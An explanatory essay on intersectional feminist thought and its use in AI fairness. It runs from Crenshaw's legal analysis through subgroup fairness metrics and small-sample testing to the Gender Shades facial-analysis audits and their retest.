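# Intersectional feminist approaches to designing and auditing AI systems and writing technical standards

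## What is intersectional feminism, and why would it matter for an AI system?

Intersectional feminism is a branch of feminist thought that grew largely out of the work of Black women in the United States. It holds that racism, sexism, class disadvantage, ableism and similar systems work together, so that a Black woman or a disabled migrant can suffer harms that would be missed by looking at race, sex or disability alone. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named this idea intersectionality in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), which examined how American courts had handled discrimination suits by Black women. Researchers and activists have since applied it to AI systems that judge people, such as programs that match faces, rank job applicants or score would-be tenants. A common bias check for these programs, the single-category test, compares women with men, or one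 racial group with another. Intersectional feminists point out that a system can pass both comparisons and still fail a combined group, one whose members share two or more such attributes, such as Black women.

### The General Motors case

In January 1974, during a recession, General Motors cut the workforce at its St. Louis assembly plant. Its contract with the United Automobile Workers required it to lay off the most recently hired workers first. Five Black women who had worked at the plant, including Emma DeGraffenreid, sued the company and the union, and asked to represent all the Black women the company had discriminated against.

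The plant's history explains why they sued as Black women. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), it had employed one Black woman before 1970, a janitor. Until May of that year, the company kept women off most of the assembly line, citing state laws on women's working hours. It employed some women in the "cushion room", where workers made seats and upholstery, but none of them were Black. The plant then hired 6 Black women as production workers in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. The layoffs cut its workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378, but every Black woman in production lost her job, and the janitor was the only Black woman who remained.

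The layoff rule used neither race nor sex. It worked like a simple algorithm that sorts workers by hiring date and selects the newest for layoff. But a woman whom the company would have turned away in 1965 could not have a 1965 hiring date, so the plaintiffs argued that the rule perpetuated the old exclusion.

In 1976 the federal district court refused to consider the claim in that form. The women could sue over "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". Neither claim alone fitted what had happened to them. On sex, the judge reasoned that the company had hired women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, so the seniority system had no exclusion of women to perpetuate, but those women were white. On race, he thought the claim viable and wanted to fold it into another suit over race discrimination at the same plant, although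 a common retelling says he found no discrimination because the company employed Black men. The women objected that merging the suits would defeat the purpose of a case about Black women. When the judge in the other suit refused to merge them, the court dismissed the women's case entirely. The other plaintiffs later won in part, but, as Crenshaw notes, their suit never addressed the seniority system.

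In July 1977, the appeals court did not fully accept this reasoning, but it upheld the dismissal of the seniority claim because the Supreme Court had just decided that a neutral seniority system stays lawful even if it perpetuates discrimination from before the Act. That rule would also have defeated the same claim from Black men or white women. The appeals court also revived the race claim. DeGraffenreid is therefore better evidence of one court's reasoning than of the eventual state of American law. Crenshaw herself cites a federal appeals court that had accepted by 1980 that Title VII, the employment part of the Act, protects Black women.

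### What Crenshaw concluded

Crenshaw criticized what she called a "single-axis framework", which treats discrimination as disadvantage along one category at a time. White women's experience sets the pattern for sex discrimination, and Black men's experience sets the pattern for race discrimination. A Black woman is protected only to the extent that her experience resembles one or the other. Crenshaw compared her position to standing in a traffic intersection, where she can be hit by a car from one direction or by several cars from different directions, and the skid marks may not show which driver caused the injury. She argued that Black women sometimes face the same discrimination as white women, sometimes the same as Black men, sometimes both together, and sometimes discrimination specific to Black women that isn't the sum of the other two.

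Crenshaw's article also discusses Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, in which a Black woman alleged race and sex discrimination in promotions. The court held that she could not represent white women, because she had complained as a Black woman, and it would not let her represent Black men either. She therefore could not rely on the company's overall figures for women or for Black employees, only on those for Black women, who held between 0 and 2.2 percent of first-level supervisory posts in the years at issue. Promoting two more Black women would have produced the expected number, and the court declined to infer discrimination from so small a gap. Software tests on small groups can run into the same difficulty. Crenshaw criticizes this court for considering Black women only as a separate group, and the St. Louis court for refusing to consider them separately at all. She concedes that the two complaints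 seem to contradict each other, and answers that Black women can suffer discrimination in more than one way. A fair test, in court or in a laboratory, therefore has to be able to look at both the combined group and the larger groups its members belong to.

Crenshaw used a second image to draw a larger conclusion. In a basement, everyone who suffers some disadvantage stands on one another's shoulders, with the people who bear the most disadvantages at the bottom. The people upstairs open a hatch, but only for those who would be upstairs too if not for a single disadvantage. Those nearest the ceiling climb through and the rest stay where they are. Counting the people below more accurately would not let more of them through. Crenshaw argued that adding Black women to the existing categories would not solve the problem either, because those categories took the better-off members of each group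 as their standard.

### Interlocking systems and the matrix of domination

Black feminists had been making a related argument since the 1970s, as a political claim rather than a proposal about measurement. The Combahee River Collective formed in Boston in 1974 and took its name from a Civil War raid, organized by Harriet Tubman, that freed more than 700 enslaved people. The *Combahee River Collective Statement* (Smith, Smith and Frazier, 1977) described gender, race, class and sexuality as interlocking systems. If these systems sustain one another, nobody can expect to dismantle one and leave the others intact. The Combahee River Collective (1977) reasoned that if Black women were free, everyone else would have to be free too, since Black women's freedom would require destroying all these systems. Its members were socialists, but they doubted that a socialist revolution would liberate them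 unless it was also feminist and anti-racist.

The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins (1990), in *Black Feminist Thought in the Matrix of Domination*, turned this idea into a research framework. She objected to "additive" accounts, which start with gender and then add race, class and age. She instead proposed a single structure, the matrix of domination, in which each system of oppression depends on the others to function. Few people in it are purely victims or purely oppressors. White women, for example, are disadvantaged by their gender but advantaged by their race.

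Collins (2017), in *The Difference That Power Makes*, sorts the workings of power into four domains and illustrates them with efforts to suppress Black and Latino votes in the 2016 US presidential election. Her early version had three levels: personal biography, community and social institutions.

| Domain | Where power works | Collins's example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Public policies that organize and regulate institutions | Legal action to declare voters ineligible |
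| Disciplinary | The way people use rules and surveillance to uphold a hierarchy, or to challenge it | Moving a polling place into the sheriff's office |
| Cultural | Media, schooling and other sources of ideas that justify inequality or criticize it | False stories of widespread voter fraud |
| Interpersonal | What individuals experience in dealing with one another | Encouraging white citizens to patrol polling places |

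Collins calls this a heuristic and does not claim that one domain drives the others. An investigator can use it as a list of places to look, but will need other evidence to work out which domains caused the harm. She also holds that the matrix differs from country to country. Racism, capitalism and sexism combine differently in Brazil than in the United States, even though both countries have a history of slavery. A list of combined groups that suits an AI test in the United States may therefore leave out the ones that matter most elsewhere.

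### How the ideas reached computing

Designers and community organizers brought this thinking into technology under the name design justice. Thirty of them drafted principles at a workshop in Detroit in 2015, and the Design Justice Network released a list of ten in 2018. Its members commit, among other things, to center the people a design directly affects, to put its impact on a community before the designer's intentions, and to treat the designer as a facilitator rather than an expert. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a member of the network's steering committee, uses a story from an airport to explain what is at stake in *#TravelingWhileTrans, Design Justice, and Escape from the Matrix of Domination* (2020).

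When a traveler steps into a body scanner at an American airport, the operator presses a button for male or female. Software then compares the body with a statistical norm for that sex and highlights whatever deviates. Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and trans, sets off an alarm at the chest if the operator picks male and at the groin if the operator picks female. A pat-down follows, and the rules call for an officer of the traveler's own gender, which again leaves two options. Every component may be working as its makers intended, but the data, the button and the search are all based on the assumption that there are two kinds of body. Costanza-Chock adds that Black women often face invasive searches of their hair, that the system is biased against Sikh men and Muslim women who cover their heads, and that prostheses trigger alarms, and concludes that people who belong to several of these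 groups run the highest risk. This is plausible, but the account includes no alarm rates for any combined group, so it cannot show how large the extra risk is.

In an earlier essay, *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination* (July 2018), Costanza-Chock observed that most bias audits of the time looked at error rates along one variable, such as race or gender, and called this an important but insufficient advance. Such an audit treats race and gender separately, much as the St. Louis court did in the lawsuit. Costanza-Chock wanted intersectional thinking in training data, benchmarks, audits and technical standards, and cited Joy Buolamwini's then-recent finding that computer vision performed worst on images of Black women.

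Data feminism is a neighboring effort that began in data science. Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein set out its seven principles in a 2020 book, *Data Feminism*:

- examine power, meaning who gains and who loses from the way institutions and systems are set up
- challenge power, for instance by collecting "counterdata" about people and problems that existing datasets leave out
- rethink binaries and hierarchies, which could mean questioning the scanner's two buttons
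- elevate emotion and embodiment, so that what a person learns from living in a particular body counts as knowledge
- consider context
- embrace pluralism
- make labor visible, including the work of people, many of them in poorer countries, who label training data for low pay

In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) restated all seven data feminism principles for AI and proposed two more, on environmental impact and consent. They also broadened the first principle, arguing that examining power in AI now has to include economic power because corporations have come close to capturing the field's research. Academics and public bodies have adopted the original principles, which suggests that the principles are appealing but is not evidence that the resulting systems work better.

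### The narrow and the broad reading

People who use the term "intersectionality" in discussions of AI often mean different things by it. Some use it narrowly, to mean measuring a system's results across combined groups and making those results more equal. Others use it broadly, to mean examining the power, history and institutions around a system and acting to change them, with measurement as one tool.

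Tenant screening, which Klein and D'Ignazio discuss, looks quite different under each reading. A screening service uses eviction records, arrest records and credit scores to predict whether an applicant can pay the rent, and landlords use the rating to choose tenants. An auditor who takes the narrow reading would sort past applicants into combined groups and compare their ratings. If the service recommended Black women less often than Black men, white women or white men who paid their rent just as reliably, the auditor would report the gap, and the company could close it by adjusting the model or dropping a misleading input.

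An auditor who takes the broad reading would want those figures too, but would first examine where the records come from and whom the service benefits. The records are poor because there is no standard way of publishing or scraping them, and they come from a housing market in which race has long shaped who lives where and on what terms. The service also favors landlords, who can learn almost everything about a tenant, while tenants have no comparable tool for finding out whether a landlord evicts people unfairly or neglects the building. Klein and D'Ignazio would put the effort into systems that serve tenants. Costanza-Chock raises related concerns in Public Books' *Designing AI with Justice*, including who gets to build AI, whom the builders imagine as users, what the goals are, and whose power the system strengthens. Costanza-Chock says design justice "goes beyond fairness" (quoted in Berkman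 Klein Center, 2019).

The same product can therefore pass on the narrow reading and fail on the broad one. This would happen if the service turned away reliable tenants from every combined group at the same rate, because of the same bad records. The broad reading can still miss differences between combined groups. Klein and D'Ignazio argue that these services disproportionately burden people of color, but their discussion of screening does not say whether Black women fare worse than Black men. That cannot be determined from housing history without counting the outcomes for each group.

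### Audits, standards and participation

People who try to put either reading into practice mostly use bias audits, technical standards and participatory design. A bias audit is a structured examination of whether an AI system treats groups of people differently. The system's maker, a hired auditor or an outsider with no ties to the company can carry it out. An audit can find a harm that nobody then fixes, so proving that tests of combined groups find hidden problems does not prove that publishing the results changes anything.

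A technical standard is a document in which the members of a standards body agree on how to make, test or manage something. Following it is usually voluntary. In the 2018 essay, Costanza-Chock lists standards bodies, including the International Organization for Standardization, among the institutions that affect how AI distributes benefits and harms. A standard that told testers to compare results by sex and then, separately, by race would apply the St. Louis court's reasoning to every product whose maker followed it.

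Participatory design means designing a system with the people it affects and giving them some influence over decisions, not just asking for their opinion. The case for it rests partly on an idea from Black feminist thought, that all knowledge comes from a particular position and that people at the bottom of a hierarchy notice things about it that others miss. This is a good reason to expect participation to produce better systems, but auditing error rates alone is not enough to tell whether it improves the systems or the lives of the people who helped design them.

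## How is bias across combined groups measured, and where does measurement break down?

Suppose a hiring tool screens 400 applicants, 100 from each of four groups, and selects some of them for an interview.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Black | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 102 of 200 (51%) |
| Total | 120 of 200 (60%) | 102 of 200 (51%) | 222 of 400 (55.5%) |

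Auditors in the United States usually begin with the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. The ratio is 51 ÷ 60, or 0.85, for both women and Black applicants. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of discrimination, so the tool passes on sex and on race. Black women's ratio is 42 ÷ 60, or 0.70, which fails. White women and Black men were selected at the same rate as white men, so averaging either group with Black women reduces the measured shortfall from 18 points to 9.

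Averages by race or by gender can completely hide harm to a combined group. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe a classifier that accepts every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. If the four groups are equally large, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but no Black women. They call this fairness gerrymandering and found similar violations after training ordinary models on real data.

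Testing for bias on a single category can identify the wrong group as favored. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) gives an invented example of a university that admits gender A at a higher rate than gender B within each of two racial groups. But overall it admits 83 percent of gender B and 78 percent of gender A, because most applicants of gender A belong to the racial group with the lower admission rate. An auditor who looked only at gender would conclude that the university favors gender B.

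The impact ratio also requires a yes-or-no decision, but many hiring tools produce a score. Someone has to pick a cut-off before selection rates can be compared, and New York's audit rules use the median score. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, tried this on ten models from a recruitment company whose own cut-off was 50 out of 100. They tested each model by gender and by ethnicity, for 20 tests in all. In four tests, the median and the company's cut-off put at least one group on different sides of the 0.8 line, and in three of those four, the disparity showed up only with the company's cut-off.

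### Differential fairness and subgroup fairness

The four-fifths rule has a fixed threshold and considers only the favorable outcome. Foulds and colleagues turned it into a sliding scale that covers every outcome and every combined group. They call a system ε-differentially fair if, for each outcome and any two combined groups i and j,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome | group i) ÷ P(outcome | group j) ≤ e^ε

ε is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups' rates. It is zero if all the rates are equal, and it grows as they move apart. In the hiring example, the largest ratio for selection is 60 ÷ 42, whose logarithm is about 0.36. The largest ratio for rejection is 58 ÷ 40, whose logarithm is about 0.37. The tool's ε is the larger of these two values. The four-fifths rule corresponds to an ε of about 0.22. Checking rejections matters most when a system accepts nearly everyone. If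 it accepts 99 percent of one group and 95 percent of another, it passes the four-fifths rule but rejects the second group five times as often.

Foulds and colleagues proved that a system's ε for combined groups is also an upper limit on its ε for each attribute alone. The rate for women, for example, is an average of the rates for Black women and white women, and an average can't lie outside the range of the numbers averaged. An auditor who checks the most detailed groups therefore gets a guarantee for the broader ones. The hiring example shows that checking only broader groups doesn't give a guarantee for the detailed ones, since the tool's ε is about 0.20 by sex alone but higher for combined groups.

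Kearns and colleagues use a different measure, subgroup fairness. They take the gap between a group's selection rate and the overall rate, and multiply it by the group's share of the population. Black women's rate is 13.5 percentage points below the overall rate of 55.5 percent, and they make up a quarter of the applicants, so the figure for them is 0.135 × 0.25, or about 0.034. For women as a whole it is 0.045 × 0.5, or about 0.023. The system passes if no group's figure exceeds a limit the auditor chose.

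Weighting by group size makes unfair treatment of a small group look less serious. Suppose the tool treats everyone as before, but Black women are only 5 percent of the applicants. Their figure drops from 0.034 to about 0.009, while their impact ratio is still 0.70 and ε is still 0.37. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that with a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1 percent of the population has essentially no protection, however badly the system treats it. They add that a company with few Black women in its data has an incentive not to collect more data on them, because raising their share would worsen its score.

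Kearns and colleagues weight groups by size because nobody can estimate a rate reliably from a handful of people. The weighting lets them guarantee that the figures from a large enough sample will be close to the true ones for a great many groups at once. Foulds and colleagues gave up that guarantee to protect minorities, and their own guarantee requires enough data on each group separately. Small samples do limit what an auditor can know, but the weighting deals with this by allowing small groups worse treatment. An auditor could instead report a wide margin of error for a small group and apply the same standard to its treatment as to everyone else's.

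Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, a newer measure described in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), has the same property. It is designed to work with smaller samples. An auditor can use it to find the combined group whose share differs most between the people a tool selected and the people it rejected. In the hiring example, Black women are 19 percent of the selected applicants and 33 percent of the rejected ones, a difference of about 14 points. A group that makes up 1 percent of both could never produce a difference that large.

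Kearns and colleagues also developed a way to search when there are too many groups to list. The auditor trains a second model to predict the tool's decisions from protected attributes alone. In the hiring example, guessing "selected" for everyone would be right 55.5 percent of the time. Guessing "rejected" for Black women and "selected" for everyone else would be right 59.5 percent of the time. From this improvement, the auditor can tell which group the tool treats differently. Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method is guaranteed to find the mistreated group. In practice, ordinary learning methods worked well enough for them to audit a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes.

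Differential fairness and the simple ratio of the worst-treated group's rate to the best-treated group's depend only on the two groups at the extremes. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, object that three groups with rates of 10, 20 and 80 percent then get the same score as groups with 10, 60 and 80 percent. They also trained an ordinary neural network and five fairness methods to predict people's income from census data, and measured how often each correctly identified people with the higher income. The largest gap among Black women, Black men, white women and white men was 14 points for the ordinary network. Four of the fairness methods cut it to between 3 and 7 points. But all of them, on average, still identified high earners more often in the group that had the most of them in the data than in the group that had the fewest. If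 many employers use such tools, members of the same group could be at a small disadvantage with each one.

### Multicalibration

Selection rates don't measure whether applicants can do the job. Suppose the tool instead gives each applicant a probability of doing well. It is calibrated if about 70 percent of the people who get a 70 percent score go on to do well, and likewise for every other score. A tool can be calibrated overall while underrating Black women if it overrates others to the same extent.

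Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2017, rules this out. It requires scores to be approximately right within each of a large collection of overlapping groups. If the collection includes women, Black applicants, Black women and Black women over 50, then in each of those groups, about 70 percent of the people who score 70 percent must have the predicted outcome.

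Multicalibration doesn't require equal selection rates. If the company's records show Black women doing less well in the job, a multicalibrated tool will give them lower scores. Foulds and colleagues regard measures like this as weaker from a feminist point of view, because such records often reflect poverty, racism and other unfair conditions. They accept these measures where the harm comes from wrong predictions, as in computer vision.

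Their own measure also depends on the assumption that the groups don't differ much in their underlying potential. Where a gap has a legitimate explanation, such as which university department people applied to, they offer a version that compares groups within each department. The hiring figures alone can't show which approach is right, because that depends on why fewer Black women got through. Some feminists would add that equal rates are not the same as justice.

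### Too many groups, too few people

Every additional attribute multiplies the number of combined groups. Five attributes with three values each produce 243 groups, so the 400 applicants would average fewer than two per group. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups for Europe by combining three yes-or-no attributes with three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, and they leave out age. Wolters (2024), in *Beyond Silos*, counts about 131,000 ways to combine the 17 protected attributes in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, but concedes that more than three or four are unlikely to matter in any one situation.

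Estimates for small groups are very uncertain. If a tool selects 8 of 20 people, the rate is 40 percent, with a usual 95 percent margin of error of about 21 points either way. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 19 to 61 percent. If everyone else's rate is 60 percent, that range includes both a severe disadvantage and no disadvantage. The court in Moore v. Hughes Helicopters faced a similar problem when it declined to infer discrimination from a gap of two promotions.

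The uncertainty can also produce false alarms. If a fair tool selects each person with a probability of 50 percent, and an audit covers 243 groups of 20 people each, the tool will probably select about 16 people from one group and about 4 from another by chance alone. The impact ratio between those groups would be about 0.25, far below four-fifths. Because a measure of the largest gap depends on the groups with the most extreme results, adding more groups makes the problem worse.

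### Missing data and the choice of categories

An auditor needs to know each applicant's race and sex before calculating any of this, and companies often don't have the information. The recruitment company in Filippi and colleagues' study supplied gender and ethnicity for most of its candidates, and the researchers dropped the rest, which left 77,460. Nobody can tell from the remaining data whether the tool treated the missing candidates differently. Such gaps affect tests of combined groups more than single-category tests, because a person who states a sex but not a race can count toward the figures for women but not toward those for Black women. If 80 percent of applicants answer each of five questions, and whether they answer one is unrelated to whether they answer the others, only about a third will have answered all five.

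Measuring bias also requires deciding which groups to count. Wang and colleagues experimented with the category "Asian Pacific Islander", which activists created in the late 1960s to unite very different communities. They trained models on Californian census data with one label for the whole category, with two labels (Asian and Pacific Islander), or with more than ten, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. They then tested all the models on the most detailed groups.

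The detailed labels often did not work best, even though the test used those same groups. For predicting long commutes, Kearns and colleagues' method produced the smallest gap, about 3 points, with only two labels. Models may learn too much from chance patterns in a small group's data, or some groups may be similar enough to benefit from being combined. Wang and colleagues could not predict which grouping would work best.

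The best way to handle the racial category "Other" was just as hard to predict. Wang and colleagues tried keeping it as a separate category, assigning each person in it to the race of the most similar person in the data, and leaving its members out of training. For predicting employment, a separate category was often best, which fits an earlier finding that 97 percent of people who chose "Other" in the 2000 census also identified as Hispanic. For predicting income, no approach was consistently best. Wang and colleagues also warn against letting software reassign people without human oversight, since it could, for example, assign a nonbinary person the wrong gender.

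They therefore give different advice for training and testing. Developers should use both knowledge of the setting and experiments to decide which labels to train on. Auditors should generally test the most detailed groups they can, show the margins of error, and report results for the larger groups as well. This seems right to me, but even the most detailed groups in a dataset are limited to what somebody chose to record.

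### Borrowing strength from related groups

When a group has little data, statisticians often use data from other groups to inform its estimate. Foulds and colleagues use a simple form of this, adding a small constant to each count so that a tool that rejected all three members of a group doesn't get a selection rate of exactly zero. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) was an early attempt to replace raw counts with a statistical model of the groups.

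A multilevel model estimates what race and sex each contribute, and then how far each combined group departs from what those contributions predict. The smaller the group, the more the model pulls its estimate toward the prediction. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) also uses the structure that groups share. On two public datasets and several partly artificial ones, its estimates were considerably more accurate than those from calculating each group's figure separately, especially for small groups.

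But borrowing can hide the bias the auditor is looking for. In the hiring example, white women, Black men and white men all had a selection rate of 60 percent. A model fitted only to those three groups would predict 60 percent for Black women as well. With just a few Black women in the data, a multilevel model would stay close to that prediction, and most of the harm would disappear from the results. The regression paper recommends testing whether a simpler model fits the data well enough, which helps, but that test also needs data on the small group.

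Wang and colleagues studied when related groups are a good substitute. They trained a model on one group at a time, using the same number of examples from each, and tested how well it ranked Black women. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

| What the model predicted | Trained on Black women | Trained on white women | Trained on Black men | Trained on white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
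| Income | 75 | 77 | 75 | 76 |
| Public health coverage | 74 | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| Long commute | 67 | 63 | 64 | 59 |

For income, it made little difference whose data the model was trained on. For health coverage, Black women's own data worked somewhat better, but a mixture of data from white women and Black men did almost as well. For commuting, even the best mixture fell short of a model trained on data that included Black women, so the other groups' data seemed to lack something about Black women's commutes. Some of these differences are within the margins of error, and all of them concern how well a model predicts, not what causes the patterns. Still, they suggest that borrowing other groups' data is reasonable for some tasks but not others, and that a developer needs a fair amount of data on Black women to find out which.

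Developers can also generate extra examples of an underrepresented group. Wang and colleagues are wary of this, particularly for faces, where some results strike them as close to blackface.

### What to conclude when the data are thin

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed threshold with a statistical test. The test compares a group's selection rate with everyone else's, calculates a 95 percent interval for the difference, and reports a violation only if the interval excludes zero. It uses a standard formula for large groups and a Bayesian calculation if fewer than 30 people were selected or rejected, either inside the group or outside it. The Bayesian calculation starts by treating all selection rates as equally likely, then updates those probabilities with the observed counts.

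In the hiring example, Black women's selection rate is 18 points below everyone else's, with an interval of about 7 to 29 points, so the test detects a violation. If each group had only 20 people and the tool selected 8 Black women and 12 people from each of the other groups, the gap would grow to 20 points and the impact ratio would fall to 0.67. But the interval would include zero, so the test would not detect a violation.

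Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a tool rejects 90 percent of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before their test can detect a disadvantage. A fair tool would reject all 35 members by chance about 2.5 percent of the time, and it would reject every member of a smaller group more often. Many employers reject most of their applicants, so this limit will matter in practice.

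The test can also detect gaps that a fixed threshold misses. In census data, Ferrara and colleagues found a large group whose gap was below a common 10-point threshold but too consistent to be chance. A significance test can't determine whether such a gap is big enough to matter.

If the test finds no violation, the tool may be fair, or there may be too little data to detect a violation. Himmelreich and colleagues treat this as a question about the burden of proof. Their "optimist" presumes a system is fair until the data prove otherwise, and their "pessimist" presumes it is unfair. Both ask whether every group gets good enough results, rather than equal ones. The optimist scores each group at the top of its margin of error, and the pessimist scores it at the bottom. The system's overall score is that of the worst-scoring group.

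They use accuracy as their example, but the formula works for any rate where higher is better. If the tool selects 42 of 100 Black women, the optimist's estimate of the rate is 50 percent and the pessimist's is 34 percent. If it selects 8 of 20, the optimist's estimate rises to 58 percent and the pessimist's drops to 22 percent. A company can therefore benefit from not collecting data under the optimist's rule. Himmelreich and colleagues tested this on 18 standard datasets and found that the optimist's score tended to rise with more data. However, they were training new models on the additional data, which made the models better. A company that only audits a finished tool wouldn't get that improvement.

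The same issue comes up when developers try to train fairer models. Foulds and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, with a penalty for exceeding the ε that matches the four-fifths rule. The penalty lowered accuracy from 83.9 to 82.3 percent. It reduced ε from 1.65 to 0.38 when measured on the model's probabilities, but only from 2.12 to 1.68 when measured on its yes-or-no predictions. An ε of 1.68 still allows one group's rate to be about five times another's. A penalty on probabilities can miss unfairness in the decisions because two groups just above and just below the cut-off have nearly the same probabilities but opposite results.

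*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (November 2026) addresses both this problem and the problem of chance. Its training method, SAFER, concentrates on cases near the cut-off, where decisions can change. It also applies most of its penalty to the part of a gap that chance could not explain. For Black women in the hiring example, that part would be about 7 of the 18 points, the lower end of the interval. With 20 people per group, it would be zero.

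In tests on five datasets, SAFER predicted better than six other fairness methods when the researchers compared only versions that at least halved the statistically confirmed unfairness. On one German credit dataset, the lead over the next-best method was within the margin of error. Almost none of the gaps in that dataset were statistically clear. When the researchers switched off the check for chance, the model corrected noise, and a strong penalty made its predictions about as good as coin tosses.

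The paper acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group can go unconfirmed, in which case SAFER does not apply the correction that would reduce it. This builds the optimist's presumption into the model's training. A developer who shared the pessimist's view would have to collect more data on a small group before using the tool on its members. The paper also leaves open what to do when the developer is unsure who belongs to which group.

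## What have tests of combined groups found, and did the systems improve?

Auditors are usually limited to the combined groups in a company's records, and many of these are too small to test. In the best-known audit of combined groups, Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research avoided this problem by choosing the people to include. In 2017, they tested commercial software that labels a photographed face male or female. Buolamwini and another colleague tested the same companies' products again in 2018, so there are results from before and after the companies heard about their products' failures.

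### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) began with two collections of faces that researchers already used to test facial analysis software. People with lighter skin made up 80 percent of one and 86 percent of the other. The first, from a US government agency, contained 500 people, only 22 of them women with darker skin. A product could have mislabeled all 22 and still scored above 95 percent accuracy.

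They therefore assembled a new set of portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. These parliaments publish official portraits and have a high share of women, and people in the African and Nordic countries tend to have skin colors near opposite ends of the human range. About 270 of the members were women with darker skin.

Buolamwini and Gebru sorted the faces by skin type rather than race, because people whom Americans call Black have many skin tones and racial categories vary from country to country. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. It runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, and they counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The scale gives little detail on darker skin, since three of its six types can describe people who look white. Three people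 labeled the faces, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. For gender, the labelers relied on names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance, and used two categories because the products did.

The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, which offered them to developers to build into their own software. In April and May 2017, they mislabeled these shares of each group:

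| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

An auditor who tested by gender alone or skin type alone would have found a problem, since every product did worse on women than on men and worse on darker skin than on lighter skin, but would have misdescribed it. Face++, for example, had its lowest error rate on darker-skinned men. An auditor who looked only at skin type would have concluded that it failed darker-skinned people in general, because it mislabeled 16.5 percent of them and only 4.7 percent of lighter-skinned people.

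The error rates for darker-skinned women were also higher than the sum of the separate effects of sex and skin color, the pattern Crenshaw had described in discrimination law. Compared with lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's error rate was 1.7 percentage points higher for lighter-skinned women and 6.0 points higher for darker-skinned men. Adding the two gives 7.7 percent for darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was 20.8 percent. The same calculation gives 5.9 percent for Face++ and 18.8 percent for IBM, but both actual rates were close to 35 percent.

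The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so poor photographs might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were about as sharp as the European ones and 91 of the 437 members had lighter skin. Microsoft's product mislabeled 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women there and made no errors on anyone else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, but if the product had failed on them just as often, the chance of no errors would have been less than one in a thousand. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the training data contained too few people with facial features or ways of presenting their gender similar to those of the darker-skinned women. They couldn't check, because the companies didn't disclose their training data.

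### The retest

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies on December 19, 2017, and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about six months. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same faces through the new versions in August 2018. They also tested two companies the first audit had not covered, Amazon and the small face recognition company Kairos.

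| Company | In the first audit? | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 0.0% |

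The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 19 percentage points at Microsoft, 30 at Face++ and 18 at IBM. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate of the four groups for every product, but no group's error rate rose by much, and the companies' overall error rates fell by 6 to 8 points.

Some evidence suggests that the audit led to these improvements. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their updates, and Microsoft described changes to its training data and testing. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had error rates in 2018 much like those of the three named companies a year earlier, as one would expect if naming a company made the difference.

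The comparison is weaker than it looks, however. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as quickly from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose them at random; they picked Amazon because it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. The companies in the first audit might have been planning updates anyway. A commentary in Communications of the ACM says the study does not prove that the audit caused the changes, but does show that companies could reduce the bias. I think the speed of the updates, the companies' own statements and the large gains for the worst-treated group make it likely that the audit had some effect. The study's design can't separate the effect of the private warning from that of the press coverage or the competition between named rivals.

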